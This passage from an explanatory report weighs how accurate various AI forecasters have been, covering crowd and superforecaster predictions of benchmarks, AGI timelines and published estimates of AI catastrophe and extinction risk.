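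The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, worked with the organisation AI Digest to collect forecasts of AI's progress during 2025 from 413 people, and this crowd was more accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* finds that the median forecasts were about right on benchmark scores, too low on company revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Some of the project's own staff, who expect rapid change, overestimated progress on individual tests.

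The participants chose to take part and mostly followed AI closely, which probably explains why they did better than the tournament's superforecasters. Their forecasts also covered a shorter period. Of the 413 forecasters, 275 answered after OpenAI showed o3's results in December 2024. The model was much better than its predecessors at difficult reasoning problems, so these forecasters started from more recent evidence than those who answered earlier.

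Company leaders and other famous forecasters tend to err in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026, and only the one about the Olympiad medal came true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months.

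For benchmarks one or two years ahead, the evidence favours people who follow AI closely, whether specialists or volunteers, over superforecasters whose record is in general forecasting. It favours the AI Futures crowd most, though the evidence for that crowd covers only one year. None of these results measures the accuracy of the Metaculus community prediction. Officials can reasonably treat it as similar to the AI Futures crowd, because its members are also volunteers interested in AI, but this is an inference from who takes part.

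### From one year to several decades

Scoring well on forecasts of next year's test results does not show that someone can predict when AGI will arrive. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the near future. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. A forecast for 2036 has a horizon about twelve times as long as 300 days. Samotsvety (2023), a group of successful forecasters, cautioned alongside its own AGI estimates that its record came mostly from questions that settled within a year.

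The same problem applies to AI forecasting systems. They now match leading human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists an open problem: how much their performance declines on other kinds of questions.

The median participant in the AI Futures survey expected AI that is better than people at every cognitive task by 2030. Participants' forecasts of 2025 benchmark results were about right, but this does little to support the 2030 date, because those who expected such AI by 2030 and those who expected it later scored about equally well. The two groups agreed about the next year's test results and disagreed about what would follow from them, for example whether a system that passes programming tests will soon be able to run a company.

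Milestones that researchers had placed decades away provide some evidence on longer forecasts. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions with a million-dollar reward. That meant about 2050. A year later, according to Todd, the date was about 2054, although the forecast date for HLMI in the same survey moved five years closer. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof, and checking could take years, but if the proof is correct, the researchers were wrong by more than a quarter of a century.

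Researchers have also predicted milestones too early. Respondents to the first AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that by 2022 machines would provide phone banking as well as people do. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a writer who graded the milestones judged that this one had not been met, but called such grading difficult and subjective.

For AGI dates, the evidence slightly favours the Metaculus crowd over the older expert surveys. The researchers' dates have moved towards the crowd's at every round, from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away at the end of 2024. People whose estimates keep moving in one direction have probably been too slow to take in new evidence, so the researchers' next estimate may well be earlier again. The same reasoning limits how far the crowd can be trusted, since its general median also fell by about seven years between October 2022 and March 2023,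 and its weakly general median has since slipped past its first deadline. A document that needs one central figure could give the general median with its middle 50%, currently March 2028 to October 2036, and put the panel's 2050 beside it to show that many specialists expect a longer wait.

### Estimates of catastrophe

No forecast of an AI catastrophe has been tested, and the published figures differ partly because they describe different events.

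| Forecasters | Event | Median or result |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Same | 3% |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Humans are extinct five years after AGI | 1% |
| AI Impacts respondents, October 2023 | Future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 5% |
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Same | 10% |
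| 272 experts convened by MIT researchers, late 2025 | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, by 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

The table shows how easily a briefing could mislead. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a trade magazine article on the MIT study, says the earlier tournament put the chance of extinction from AI near 3%. That was the AI experts' figure, and the superforecasters' was about an eighth as high. The MIT figures look far more alarming than either, but a single very expensive cyberattack could meet the study's $100 billion threshold.

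Wording also affects the answers. In 2022 the median AI Impacts respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", while another survey with a similar question got 2%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 edition for possibly leaning towards an alarmist view. The median also hides the range of opinion. When AI Impacts combined three versions of its question in the December 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

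Metaculus users have also answered conditional questions, which are harder to misquote as forecasts of doom. In June 2026 Metaculus showed a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a failure of AI, and a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will kill at least 95% of people. Multiplying these figures suggests that about 7.5% of global catastrophes would be AI disasters on that scale. To estimate the overall risk, an official would also need the chance that any global catastrophe occurs.

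The evidence does not show that any of these sources is better at forecasting catastrophe. The superforecasters have the best general record, but they misjudged AI progress more than the experts did, and anyone who expects powerful AI to come late has less reason to fear it this century. The experts' better judgement of progress is weak evidence that they can predict whether people will keep control of the systems they build. Many of the experts also chose to study these dangers because they already thought them serious, which could make their estimates too high.
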